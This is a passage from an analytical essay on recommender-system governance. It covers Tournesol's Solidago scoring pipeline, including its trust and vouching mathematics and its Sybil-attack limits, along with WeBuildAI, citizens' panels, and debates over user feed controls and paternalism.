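Part of the argument for Tournesol is that "intermediate bodies" have lost influence to platforms. Hoang and colleagues use this term for groups that stand between individuals and society at large, such as journalists, teachers, public health officials and lawmakers. These groups used to make many of the decisions about which messages to amplify, but platforms now make them instead. During the pandemic, for example, platforms had to decide what counted as health misinformation, often months before the health authorities did. Tournesol is meant to restore some of the intermediate bodies' role by building algorithms that apply their judgment to billions of decisions a minute.

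This argument supports trusting particular professions, but it does not obviously support asking the public. As Hoang described it in 2020, Tournesol would ask experts, and it would count anyone with a confirmed email address from a trusted institution as an expert. By 2021, Hoang and colleagues were inviting contributions from a diverse public and using the same kind of email address to verify that a contributor was a real person. The check therefore still favoured people who work at universities and health agencies, even though its official purpose had changed.

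Expert-led recommendation is most attractive on technical subjects that many people are mistaken about. Hoang and colleagues suggest giving experts more votes on the reliability of videos about vaccination or climate change. Experts are harder to identify when a question is partly moral. Credentials can mislead even on scientific questions. The physicist Ivar Giaever, for example, won a Nobel Prize but rejected the scientific consensus on climate change. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi therefore want to combine many experts' views, so that the others can compensate when one is wrong.

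Open contribution should bring in more people and more points of view, but it is slow. According to *Solidago*, Tournesol's users had made just over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos, or roughly 19 comparisons per active user. In *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that Tournesol had some audience but seemed to struggle to grow, despite fairly mature software.

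Hoang replies that the site need not review everything, because it only aims to identify excellent videos. This answers the problem of mute news well, since a platform could promote a few thousand excellent videos without having scores for the rest. It works less well for urgent subjects. The French COVID-19 video was most valuable in its first days, when few contributors would have had time to compare it with anything. A list of excellent videos also cannot order the hundreds of other items that might appear in someone's feed.

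### WeBuildAI and judgments that extend to new cases

In an earlier project, *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) dealt with coverage by training a model of each participant. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the neediest organisations could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity had to weigh need against distance.

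The project recruited 23 people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Fifteen of the recruits completed all the individual sessions. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations varied in eight respects, such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. A program estimated from the answers how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Participants could also set the weights themselves, then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

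When a new donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which awards points by position. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a food pantry second and a school third, while another ranks the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry wins with three points, ahead of the shelter with two and the school with one.

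When tested on past donations, the algorithm gave more food to organisations in need than the staff had, without reducing efficiency. Stray and colleagues cite the project as an example of how people affected by a recommender could help design it.

WeBuildAI shows that a few dozen answers from each person can produce a system that votes on cases no participant has seen. Videos are much harder to handle this way, because eight measurable facts describe a food donation fairly well, but no similar list would reveal whether a video is misleading. Hoang and colleagues hope to predict judgments of unrated videos from their channels or captions, which they think would probably need a larger database. If they succeed, most of Tournesol's scores will be forecasts of what contributors would say, with the same risk of error as the platforms' forecasts of survey answers.

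### Deliberation and citizens' panels

Stray and colleagues care more about the conditions under which people judge than about who does the judging. They argue that people make better evaluations when they are informed, have deliberated and perhaps look back on the experience, and they cite supporting work in political philosophy, bioethics and AI alignment. Many people, for example, report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. Their main proposal is to ask users to reflect on a month of their own recommendations. This would improve individual judgment, but platforms would still have to decide what to do when one user's considered choice harms somebody else.

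Citizens' panels combine deliberation with a collective decision. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya proposed that platforms put their most divisive policy questions, including what recommenders should reward, to assemblies of ordinary people. The organisers choose a representative group by lottery and pay its members, who spend one to three weekends learning from experts and interested parties, and at least one more discussing proposals and voting. Ovadya estimates that the process could take less than three months per issue.

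Such a panel would avoid the coverage problem by choosing the rule instead of rating the items. A hundred people could decide, for instance, that comments should count for less and accuracy for more, and the platform could apply that decision to billions of posts. The platform would still need a way to measure accuracy, and its engineers would have to turn the panel's general wishes into weights.

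There is no public example of a panel setting the objective of a working recommender. Ovadya's detailed example, in which Facebook agrees to follow any recommendation that wins more than 70 per cent of the vote, is hypothetical and concerns political advertisements. In a talk the following year, *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya (2022) described working with large platforms to start pilots, partly to let people decide whether they want bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree.

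Meta has held several deliberative forums with Stanford University, but it uses the findings to inform its teams and has not given participants the power to decide. Its third forum, in October 2024, was about how AI agents should interact with users, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*. Aytac wants to go further and give randomly selected citizens binding authority over the largest platforms' ranking algorithms, but admits that this is more utopian than voluntary councils.

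Asking every user to vote would be simpler. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests a daily ballot on temporary priorities, such as giving more space to local news. But Ovadya notes that hardly anyone responded when platforms held referendums.

### The LessWrong debate about AI alignment

Hoang also thinks that Tournesol can contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Members of LessWrong debated this soon after Tournesol opened. Hoang's boldest reason was that YouTube's recommender had a high probability of developing general, human-level intelligence within roughly ten years, which would make its objective extremely important. The member who presented the idea to the forum thought this less likely than Hoang did. One commenter objected that a much larger model might cost more to run than it earned from advertising, but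 grew less sure after working through the numbers. The same commenter thought that a company deliberately trying to build such an AI would succeed first.

A more modest reason, which does not depend on YouTube's future, is that researchers who want AI systems to learn human values need examples of people's judgments. Tournesol publishes many of its contributors' comparisons for anyone to download. The data also contain the mistakes, and possibly the attacks, that a real system would have to withstand. I think this is a good reason to study the database, but only a small part of the case for ranking videos by it.

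## How Tournesol turns human comparisons into a ranking

Contributors to Tournesol choose two YouTube videos and move a slider towards the one they would recommend more widely. The slider has 21 positions, from −10 for the left video to 10 for the right, with 0 for a tie. In 2023, Hoang and colleagues described the task as taking the algorithm's place. Tournesol's recommendation box has limited space, and the contributor decides which of the two videos should appear there more often.

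Contributors can also compare the same two videos on nine optional criteria. Three of these are reliability, importance and backfiring risks. The other six are whether a video is engaging and thought-provoking, whether it is clear and pedagogical, whether it is layman-friendly, whether it is entertaining and relaxing, whether it encourages better habits, and how well it serves diversity and inclusion. Tournesol processes each criterion separately, so the main score is not a sum of the others. A contributor who marks a video down as misleading lowers its main score only if they also rate it lower on the main question.

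Contributors can keep their judgments private, and may have good reason to when they endorse a video that criticises their government or employer. But outsiders cannot check private data for signs of manipulation, so Tournesol gives private judgments half the weight of public ones. This reduces the influence of people who are afraid to share their views openly.

### Why comparisons rather than ratings

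Tournesol asks contributors to compare videos rather than rate each one on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Hoang and colleagues worried that contributors would overuse the extremes of such a scale, and that the same rating would mean different things from different people. A maths video reviewed only by very rigorous viewers could get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video on another subject with less demanding reviewers. With comparisons, a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still agree on which of two videos is more reliable. Comparisons can also separate two videos that would both have received top marks.

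Comparing takes more effort than rating. *Solidago* acknowledges that this may drive some contributors away, but suggests that the effort may produce more thoughtful judgments.

Comparisons only partly solve the problem of personal scales, because some people still push the slider further than others to express the same preference. A comparison also doesn't show whether either video is good, so someone who compares only excellent videos can produce the same data as someone who compares only terrible ones. Tournesol has to correct for both problems later.

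The software that does this is Solidago, short for "Solid Algorithmic Governance", which has run on Tournesol since September 2023. It works in six steps:

1. Decide how far to trust each account.
2. Turn trust into voting rights on each video.
3. Turn each contributor's comparisons into scores.
4. Put all contributors' scores on a common scale.
5. Combine them into one score per video.
6. Convert that score into a number between −100 and 100 for display.

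### Trust and vouching

Creating many fake accounts to gain extra influence is called a Sybil attack. Tournesol's first defence is its list of trusted email domains, which shuts out most people. The second is vouching, in which members confirm that another user is a real person with only one account.

If every vouch carried full weight no matter how many a member gave, one malicious member could vouch for any number of fake accounts. If members instead divided a fixed amount of trust among the people they vouched for, each new vouch would reduce the share of the others, and members would be reluctant to vouch. Tournesol compromises by treating every member as also vouching for an imaginary account, the "sink", which counts as five people. If a member has vouched for n people, each of those vouches has a weight of 1/(n + 5).

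The trust of account v is then

T(v) = min{ p(v) + β × Σ V(u,v) × T(u), 1 }

where p(v) is the trust that comes from a verified email address, V(u,v) is the weight of u's vouch for v, and the sum runs over everyone who has vouched for v. The factor β, which Tournesol sets at 0.8, makes trust fade as it passes from person to person. The software starts from the email-based trust and applies the formula again and again until the numbers settle. Accounts without a trusted address start at 0. *Solidago* starts the others at 1, but Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the documentation for the software, puts the default at 0.8.

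If a nurse with a WHO email address and a trust of 0.8 vouches for one friend, the vouch has a weight of 1/6, so the friend receives 0.8 × 1/6 × 0.8, or about 0.11, in trust. If the nurse vouches for five friends, each receives 0.064, for a total of 0.32. If the nurse is malicious and vouches for a thousand fake accounts, those accounts receive slightly less than 0.64 in total.

The fake accounts can vouch for further fake accounts, which can do the same. *Solidago* proves that this does not help the attacker much. If T′ stands for everyone's trust when u's vouches are left out, then

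Σ |T(v) − T′(v)| ≤ β/(1 − β) × T′(u)

where the sum runs over all accounts. With β = 0.8, the fraction equals 4, so one person's vouching can change other people's trust by at most four times that person's own trust.

A member's vouch weights never add up to more than 1, so vouching passes on at most 0.8 of the member's trust in the first round. The accounts that receive it can pass on at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64 of the original trust, in the second round, then 0.512, and so on. The cap of 1 on anyone's trust can only reduce these amounts. The infinite sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … equals 4, so a nurse with a trust of 0.8 can create at most 4 times that, or 3.2 units of trust, among other accounts, however many there are. According to *Solidago*, earlier methods of this kind, which resemble Google's PageRank, did not limit a single account's influence in this way.

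Tournesol could tighten the limit by lowering β. At β = 0.5, the multiple would be 1 instead of 4, but the nurse's vouch for a single friend would be worth only 0.067, and people without a trusted address would find it harder to earn much influence.

The theorem limits each person's influence, so a hundred corrupt members can have a hundred times as much. It also takes the email-based trust as given. Someone who broke into the mail server of a university on Tournesol's list could create as many verified accounts as they liked. Tournesol's managers keep this list by hand, so the system's security depends a good deal on their choices.

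### Votes for people without trust

If trust alone decided voting rights, most of the public would have no vote. Tournesol's users asked for a system that values untrusted people too, so Solidago hands out some extra votes on each video. The total is at most

2 + 0.1 × (combined trust of everyone who compared the video).

Solidago finds the highest minimum vote, up to 1, that it can guarantee everyone without exceeding this total. Each person's voting right is the larger of their trust and this minimum, and Solidago then halves that right for private judgments.

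Suppose that ten verified members, each with a trust of 0.8, and 40 people with no trust publicly compare a video. The combined trust is 8, so Solidago can distribute 2.8 extra votes, and each untrusted person gets 0.07 of a vote. If only four untrusted people had taken part, each would have had 0.7 of a vote, nearly as much as a verified member's 0.8.

This gives honest newcomers substantial influence on videos that few people have rated, and it limits what a crowd of fake accounts can do. On a video that no trusted person has compared, the untrusted accounts share two votes in total, whether there are two or two thousand. But an account with no trust still has some influence, so the theorem about vouching doesn't fully describe how much influence accounts have.

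### From comparisons to one person's scores

The third step finds the set of scores that best explains one contributor's comparisons, without using any of this information about trust.

The classical method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each alternative a hidden score θ and assumes that

P(a beats b) = e^θ(a) / (e^θ(a) + e^θ(b)).

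If a's score is 1 higher than b's, a wins about 73 per cent of the time. The model allows for upsets, so one surprising result does not outweigh many earlier ones.

Bradley and Terry's original version handles only wins and losses, whereas a slider also records by how much. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extended the model to comparisons of any strength. Let r be the slider position divided by 10, counted as positive when it favours a, and let d = θ(a) − θ(b). The probability of a given r is then proportional to

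f(r) × e^(rd)

where f describes how people move the slider when two videos are equally good. Whoever uses the model has to choose f. Tournesol uses the uniform distribution, which means that a person faced with two equally good videos is as likely to push the slider all the way to one end as to leave it in the middle. Taken literally this is implausible, but it makes the mathematics convenient.

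With this choice, a contributor's scores are those that minimise

0.01 × Σ θ(a)² + Σ [ ln(sinh(d)/d) − rd ]

where the first sum covers the videos the person has compared and the second covers the comparisons. The second sum is small when the scores fit the comparisons. The first pulls every score towards zero, so that a video needs repeated support to get an extreme score.

For someone who has made only one comparison, a slider position of 2 puts the two videos 0.6 apart, 5 puts them 1.7 apart, 9 puts them 6.2 apart, and 10 puts them exactly 10 apart. Moving the slider from 9 to 10 therefore adds more distance than moving it from 0 to 5. Hoang and colleagues rejected rating scales partly because people overuse the extremes, but this formula gives more influence to people who do the same with the slider.

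The model can also rank videos that a person has never compared directly. If someone prefers B to A and C to B, each time with the slider at 5, the scores are about −1.6 for A, 0 for B and 1.6 for C.

Fageot and colleagues prove that exactly one best set of scores always exists and that a computer can find it quickly. They also prove that a video's score rises if the contributor's comparisons become more favourable to it, and that a single comparison has only a limited effect on the scores. This limit is important on a website where people often click by mistake.

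Solidago also estimates the uncertainty of each score by checking how far the score could move up or down before it fitted the comparisons noticeably worse. The upward and downward uncertainties can differ. For example, if a video's only comparison is a win with the slider at the maximum, that comparison puts no upper limit on how good the contributor thinks the video is, so the upward uncertainty is infinite. In 2021, Tournesol instead asked contributors to rate their confidence from 0 to 3 and used their answers.

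### A common scale

Each contributor's scores always add up to zero. Whether someone compares ten superb documentaries or ten conspiracy videos, about half will therefore get negative scores. Solidago has to stretch and shift each person's scale to match other people's before combining the scores.

It does this by looking at videos that two people have both scored. Suppose that Ana gives one video 1 and another −1, while Ben gives the same two videos 3 and −1. Ben's scores are 4 apart and Ana's only 2, so the software doubles Ana's scores, to 2 and −2. It then adds 1 to both, which gives 3 and −1, the same as Ben's. It applies the same stretch and shift to everything else that Ana has scored. In general, the scaled score is

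s × θ + τ

where s is the person's stretch and τ their shift. Real contributors never match this neatly. Solidago therefore works out s and τ from many pairs of videos and many other people, using averages that no single person can move very far.

The method needs people who have scored many of the same videos, and most Tournesol contributors have not. Solidago therefore selects up to 100 reference contributors, the most active among those with a trust score of at least 0.1, and fits everyone else's scale to theirs. The reference group affects how far apart a contributor's scores are, but not the order in which they rank videos. One vouch from a verified member who has vouched for nobody else is enough to meet the trust requirement.

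Solidago's scores also need a zero point. An unrated video scores 0, so if the scale were centred on the average rated video, that video would look no better than an unrated one. Tournesol's team had noticed that people mostly bring good videos to the site, so they shifted the scale on the assumption that only 15 per cent of rated videos deserve recommendation less than a random YouTube video does. *Solidago* defends this figure on the grounds that most individual scores then land around 50, which leaves room at the top to tell the best videos apart. This makes the figure convenient, but having contributors compare a random sample of YouTube videos with the rated ones would show whether it is about right.

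Finally, the software divides every score by the same number, chosen so that about 90 per cent of them fall within the intended range. Dividing by the standard deviation would not work, because many of Tournesol's scores lay more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

### Why Tournesol uses the 20 per cent quantile

Solidago then combines each video's scores from different people into one number. Tournesol uses the 20 per cent quantile, the score with about a fifth of the votes below it and four-fifths above it, rather than the mean or the median. A few extreme scores can shift a mean a lot. The median, which has half of the votes on either side, avoids that problem but ignores how strongly the people who scored the video lower object to it.

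An invented example shows how much this matters. Five equal groups of 1,000 contributors, all with the same voting rights, score two videos.

| Video | Scores from the five groups | Median | 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2, −3, −3 | 2 | −3 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

X ranks first by the median because three-fifths of the contributors love it. Y ranks first by the 20 per cent quantile because everybody thinks it is fairly good, whereas two-fifths think X is terrible. The 20 per cent rule therefore gives a large minority something close to a veto. A small minority has no such power, since X would score 2 under either rule if only 15 per cent of contributors hated it. Unlike bridging-based ranking, the 20 per cent rule also ignores whether a video's supporters usually disagree with each other.

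In practice Solidago calculates a cautious version of the quantile. Leaving uncertainty aside, the combined score is the value of m that minimises

m²/(2L) + Σ w(u) × c(u) × |m − x(u)|

where x(u) is contributor u's scaled score and w(u) is their voting right. The factor c(u) is 1 if the contributor's score is below m and α/(1 − α) if it is above. Tournesol sets α at 0.2, so scores above m count for a quarter as much as scores below it. The two sides balance when four times as many votes lie above m as below it, which is the 20 per cent quantile. To allow for uncertainty, the software replaces the distance |m − x(u)| with a smoothed version that is flatter close to x(u), so a doubtful score has little effect unless m is far away from it.

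The main text of *Solidago* reverses the two values of c, which would produce the 80 per cent quantile and put X first. This appears to be a misprint, because the appendix gives the quarter weight to the scores above m in its proof that the rule approaches the chosen quantile, and the default quantile in Tournesol's software is 0.2.

The first term, m²/(2L), keeps the score close to zero until enough people have voted. Tournesol sets L at 0.1. If five people with full votes gave the scores in the table, one from each group, Y would get 0.125 and X −0.125, far closer to zero than with 5,000 voters. The term also limits each person's influence. *Solidago* proves that if people's voting rights on a video change by some total amount, its score changes by at most L times that amount. Someone with a full vote can therefore move a video's score by at most 0.1.

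The last step turns a score x into the number that Tournesol displays,

100 × x / √(1 + x²),

so 0.5 becomes 45, 1 becomes 71 and 2 becomes 89. Tournesol does not recommend a video whose displayed score is below 20. *Solidago* notes that at least three contributors must support a video before it can pass this threshold, but this calculation lets each supporter raise the score by the full 0.1. When scores above m count for a quarter, each supporter can raise it by only 0.025, so it takes at least nine.

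This makes it very hard for fake accounts to promote a video. If nobody else has compared a video, untrusted accounts share two votes on it, which they could use to raise its displayed score to about 5.

Burying a video is easier, because a critic's vote lowers the combined score four times as much as a supporter's vote raises it. Suppose 20 fully trusted contributors all give a video high scores. Ignoring uncertainty, its combined score is 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5, which is displayed as 45. The rule for extra votes allows untrusted accounts up to four votes in total on this video. If they all give it very low scores, the combined score falls to 0.1 × (0.25 × 20 − 4) = 0.1. The displayed score is then 10, and Tournesol stops recommending the video.

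The attack gets harder as more people take part. Once 27 fully trusted contributors support the video, the untrusted accounts can no longer bring it below 20. As participation grows, the untrusted accounts' share of all votes approaches about 9 per cent, short of the 20 per cent they would need to set the score by themselves. They could still change the result on a divisive video if a little over 12 per cent of the trusted votes were already negative.

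The theorems in *Solidago* cover separate parts of the process, such as vouching and the combining of scores, but the paper offers no guarantee for all six steps together. An attacker might be able to exploit several parts at once.

The 20 per cent rule also works against some of Tournesol's own aims. *Solidago* reports how the ranking of 484 well-covered videos changed when the quantile varied between 10 and 80 per cent. The videos that lost the most places were political or dealt with polarising topics such as eating meat. Hoang's example of a message worth promoting was a video about eating less meat, the kind of video that a rule favouring consensus tends to rank lower.

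### Tests on simulated users

Nobody knows the true worth of a real video, so Solidago's developers tested it on invented ones, where they could check how closely its scores matched the true ones. They simulated 30 users and either 50 or 100 videos, and repeated each test 100 times. Each video had two hidden features, which trustworthy users valued in roughly the same way, while untrustworthy users wanted the exact opposite.

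One test varied the share of trustworthy users from 1 to 100 per cent, and the scores became more accurate as the share rose. With a small L, which limits each person's influence, the scores still correlated positively with the truth, apparently even when most users were untrustworthy. When most users were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate scores because tighter limits reduced the influence of trustworthy users.

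The other test concerned users who prefer to compare videos they already like. This preference made the scores less accurate, especially when the software hardly adjusted people's scales. The result supports the scaling step, since Tournesol's real contributors seem to choose videos in much the same way.

Conditions in these simulations were favourable to Solidago in two ways. Every user with a trusted email address was honest, so the tests left out the case of the hacked university. The trustworthy users also broadly agreed about which videos were good, whereas real contributors can be honest and still disagree about politics or meat. Because the tests combined scores with the median, they provide no evidence about the 20 per cent quantile that Tournesol uses.

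### Use on the real site

Hoang and colleagues report that by August 2023, over 7,000 contributors had made more than 137,000 comparisons of 27,000 videos and were adding over 2,000 comparisons a week. *Solidago*, from September 2024, gives a total of 190,000 comparisons. If both totals were current when published, contributors added fewer than 1,000 comparisons a week in between, less than half the earlier pace.

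More recent figures exist only for the browser extension, which shows Tournesol's recommendations on the YouTube home page. The Firefox version had 1,968 users in December 2025 and 1,707 by May 2026. According to a February 2026 listing, the Chrome version had more than 4,000. The extension works without a Tournesol account, so some of these users may never contribute a comparison.

Tournesol also has few comparisons per video. Each comparison involves two videos, so the 2024 total averages about 11 comparisons for each of the site's 35,000 videos. The quantile test used the 484 videos in the public data with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors, which are 1.4 per cent of the videos on the site. For security reasons, contributors affect only the videos they have compared, so Solidago, unlike WeBuildAI in its work on food donations, cannot fill the gaps by predicting their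 judgments of other videos.

The deployment shows that volunteers can supply enough comparisons to run such a system, and that a server with four processor cores can turn them into scores in 40 minutes. Several active users told the team that Solidago interpreted their judgments much better than the previous algorithm had, but the team did not survey users systematically. The team also had not measured whether using Tournesol every day changes which videos people watch. *Solidago* lists this among the questions for future experiments. Researchers could test it by giving the extension to a random half of a group of volunteers and recording what everyone watched. They would also have to follow what people learned and did afterwards to find out whether viewers or anyone else were better off.

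## The case for letting each user decide

Advocates of individual choice agree that clicks and watch time are poor evidence of what people value, but they think the wrong remedy is a score that is the same for everyone, such as the one Tournesol gives each video. They want recommenders to follow each person's own considered choice.

### What people want to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another celebrity video, and second-order desires (a kind of higher-order preference), such as wishing one didn't want to. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that living authentically depends partly on acting on the desires one endorses after reflection. A lawyer who chose the job to please her parents but really wants to paint falls short of this in her work.

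According to Brown, a recommender that learns only from behaviour cannot help, because behaviour does not reveal which desires a person endorses. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, hated it, or been drawn to it despite thinking such videos are a waste of time. They may not have been watching at all, because their spouse had started talking to them. In each case the system records twelve seconds and recommends more videos like it.

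This is convincing about a short pause but less so about behaviour in general. Brown also cites an experiment in which economists let people set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them to the end, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Setting a limit is behaviour too, and it is good evidence of a higher-order preference because people do it in advance. Platforms could learn from choices like these, but they mostly record what people do while scrolling.

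Brown's account of authenticity also requires people to understand themselves, which recommenders sometimes help them do. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. But people can also draw the wrong conclusion. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman in London sees a lot of conservative religious content because the system is responding to her neighbourhood. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives.

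Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their recommendations. "People like you watched this" would not have helped her, since she needed to know how they were like her. Facebook took a small step in this direction in 2019 by adding a "Why am I seeing this post?" button. Facebook's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) called it the company's first explanation of ranking inside the app. Recommendations have become harder to explain as the models have grown more complex.

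Giving users more control could also prevent discoveries like House's, because she would probably never have asked for that music. Brown suggests that a system could tell users which group they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what that group watches.

### Attention as a moral skill

*Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) focuses more on what people owe each other. If your friend is depressed after a divorce, you ought to notice her posts. A recommender optimized for clicks will show you celebrity gossip instead if you are more likely to click on it, even if you wish you weren't.

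Schuster and Lazar's more surprising claim is that even a recommender that always showed you the right posts would be a problem. If you read a friend's posts only because they appear in your feed, you will forget about her when they stop appearing. They also expect people to lose a skill they leave to a machine, as drivers used to an automatic gearbox get worse at changing gear. They acknowledge that the evidence for this effect in recommenders is indirect.

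The argument fits awkwardly with the case for individual choice because its standard is what people ought to pay attention to. Someone who calmly decided to ignore a suffering friend would still be in the wrong. The argument also counts against every kind of automatic ranking. Reading an article only because Tournesol ranks it highly is no better in this respect than reading it because YouTube does, and the same is true of following a personal assistant that someone sets up once and then obeys. Schuster and Lazar answer that an assistant could give reasons, which the user could then accept or reject. For example, it might explain that it is showing an upsetting political post because an important referendum is coming up.

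### The paternalism objection

Critics of collective judgment can argue that a public score is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Adults are entitled to decide what to read and watch, because it is their time and they know things about their own lives that no contributor to a website could know. When a viewer's clicks conflict with the collective score, defenders of the score can reply that the clicks were impulsive, but that reply fails if the viewer has thought about it and still disagrees. For example, a nurse who works nights in intensive care may decide, on reflection, to watch nothing but snooker at home. If the system adds public health videos because other people think they deserve a large audience, it overrides a choice the nurse has thought through.

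Voting also seems unnecessary for recommendations. A town has to vote on where to build a road because everybody will use the same one, but a million people can each watch a different video. The votes that make up the score may also come from a few thousand volunteers whom the viewer never chose. Cunningham reports that engineers use a similar argument to defend engagement metrics. The argument is stronger as a defence of individual choice, because it then rests on what people want after reflection rather than on what they click on.

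The objection is weak against Tournesol as it exists, because people choose to install its browser extension and follow the crowd's recommendations, and they can still search for videos with low scores. It would matter much more if YouTube used such scores for everyone by default. But every platform needs some default, and most users will probably keep it, so advocates of individual choice also have to say what people who choose nothing should see.

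The main reply to the objection is that the interference can protect other people rather than the viewer, as with the French COVID-19 video. On an engagement-ranked platform, each view also has a small influence on what other people see and what creators make, although few viewers intend this. Schuster and Lazar describe a feedback loop in which engagement with an item leads the system to recommend it to more people, who then engage with it too, so that popular trivia can crowd out more important material. They also cite research showing that moralised posts get more engagement, which gives people a reason to write more of them.

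A platform could break part of this loop by ranking each user's feed only by that user's instructions. But creators would still make whatever found an audience, and a considered choice can harm others as much as an impulsive one. For example, some people sincerely want videos that say vaccines are dangerous. The Twitter study mentioned earlier also found that ranking by stated preference favours political content that users already agree with.

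The paternalism objection is strongest for comedy, music and hobbies, and weakest for medical advice in an epidemic or false claims about how to vote. Videos about gambling or extreme dieting mainly endanger the person watching, so demoting them for that person's sake is paternalistic. With these videos, people's behaviour is also especially likely to conflict with their higher-order preferences, so individual controls can help a lot.

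News is a harder case because many people want accurate news but cannot check it themselves, and they might reasonably choose to rely on someone who can. Brown mentions political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal to let users pick a filter run by a group of universities that vouches for sources. Users who picked it would get a collective judgment by their own choice.

### Telling the feed what to show

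In October 2026 Facebook began letting users type what they want to see into a chatbot. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can also add topics to the interests the system has inferred, or remove them, and that changes take effect immediately. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The answer could distinguish a video someone hated from one that bored them, which addresses part of Brown's complaint.

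Meta's other apps have similar features. According to Social Media Today, Instagram tested its topic controls on short videos in October 2025 and extended them to the main feed in June 2026. Oddly, users cannot ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as the full headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) points out. Later that month, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that new tests still left out some of users' biggest requests. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has acknowledged the underlying problem in a post quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He wrote that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting what they want, and that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of accounts they never decided to follow.

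Australia is consulting on whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Even if this is true on average, it is a weak argument against an option that people can switch off if they dislike it.

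A typed request can enter the usual ranking formula as one more term. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, had a language model judge whether a person who made a given request would approve of a given item. They then trained cheaper models to imitate these judgments, so that each new request needs only one language-model computation. The score becomes

Score = Σ (weight × P(action)) + w × P(approve | request)

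where the last probability is the predicted chance that the user would approve of the item, given what they asked for.

In the worked example at the start, with a weight of 1 for likes and 10 for comments, the angry video scored 0.68 and the explainer 0.35. Suppose the user types "less outrage, more explanation", and the model predicts approval of 0.1 for the angry video and 0.8 for the explainer. The platform decides how much the request counts by setting w, the weight on predicted approval. With w at 0.4, the angry video still ranks first, by 0.72 to 0.67. With w at 1, the explainer ranks first, by 1.15 to 0.78. The order changes when w passes about 0.47.

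Platforms don't necessarily reveal how much weight they give users' requests. On Meta's Threads, users can change their feed for three days by posting a request that begins "Dear Algo". Meta did not disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

Carroll and colleagues also tried their method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. The participants felt more in control and more satisfied, and engaged no less. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and people probably know more clearly what films they want than what they want from a social media feed.

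### Whether controls work and who uses them

The best test of an existing control is a study of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used automated accounts to find out what happens when someone loses interest in a topic. The researchers had one account watch every cooking video it came across, copied its history to several new accounts, and made those accounts behave differently for the next 200 videos.

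| Treatment of cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. The button therefore worked, and its effect outweighed that of having just watched the video. A larger set of 15 runs also covered fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, pressing the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did, and in the other five the two had about the same effect.

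The effect did not always last. When accounts stopped pressing the button and went back to watching the topic, the topic returned in five of the 15 runs, meaning that they got significantly more of it than accounts that kept pressing. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, it returned in 11 runs. TikTok may be right to treat renewed watching as a change of mind, but the system cannot tell a change of mind from a relapse by watch time alone. Somebody trying to give up betting videos might want their earlier instruction to stand until they cancel it.

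The accounts in this test pressed the button on every video they recognised as on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do. They also went back to engaging fully with the topic, so the results don't show the effect of a single lapse. Real users first have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

At most a few per cent of people use such settings on most platforms in the workshop mentioned earlier. Brown replies that this finding applies to today's crude controls and might not apply to a recommender that people can talk to. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) gives this hope some support, citing solid evidence that control makes people more satisfied even when the recommendations become less accurate. But it also notes that controls don't help people who feel that something is wrong with their feed but can't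 say what. Conversation still takes effort, too. *PILOT* (2025) describes Bonsai, which builds a Bluesky feed from goals written in plain language. Its users valued the transparency but found it more work than using an ordinary feed.

### Choosing among other people's feeds

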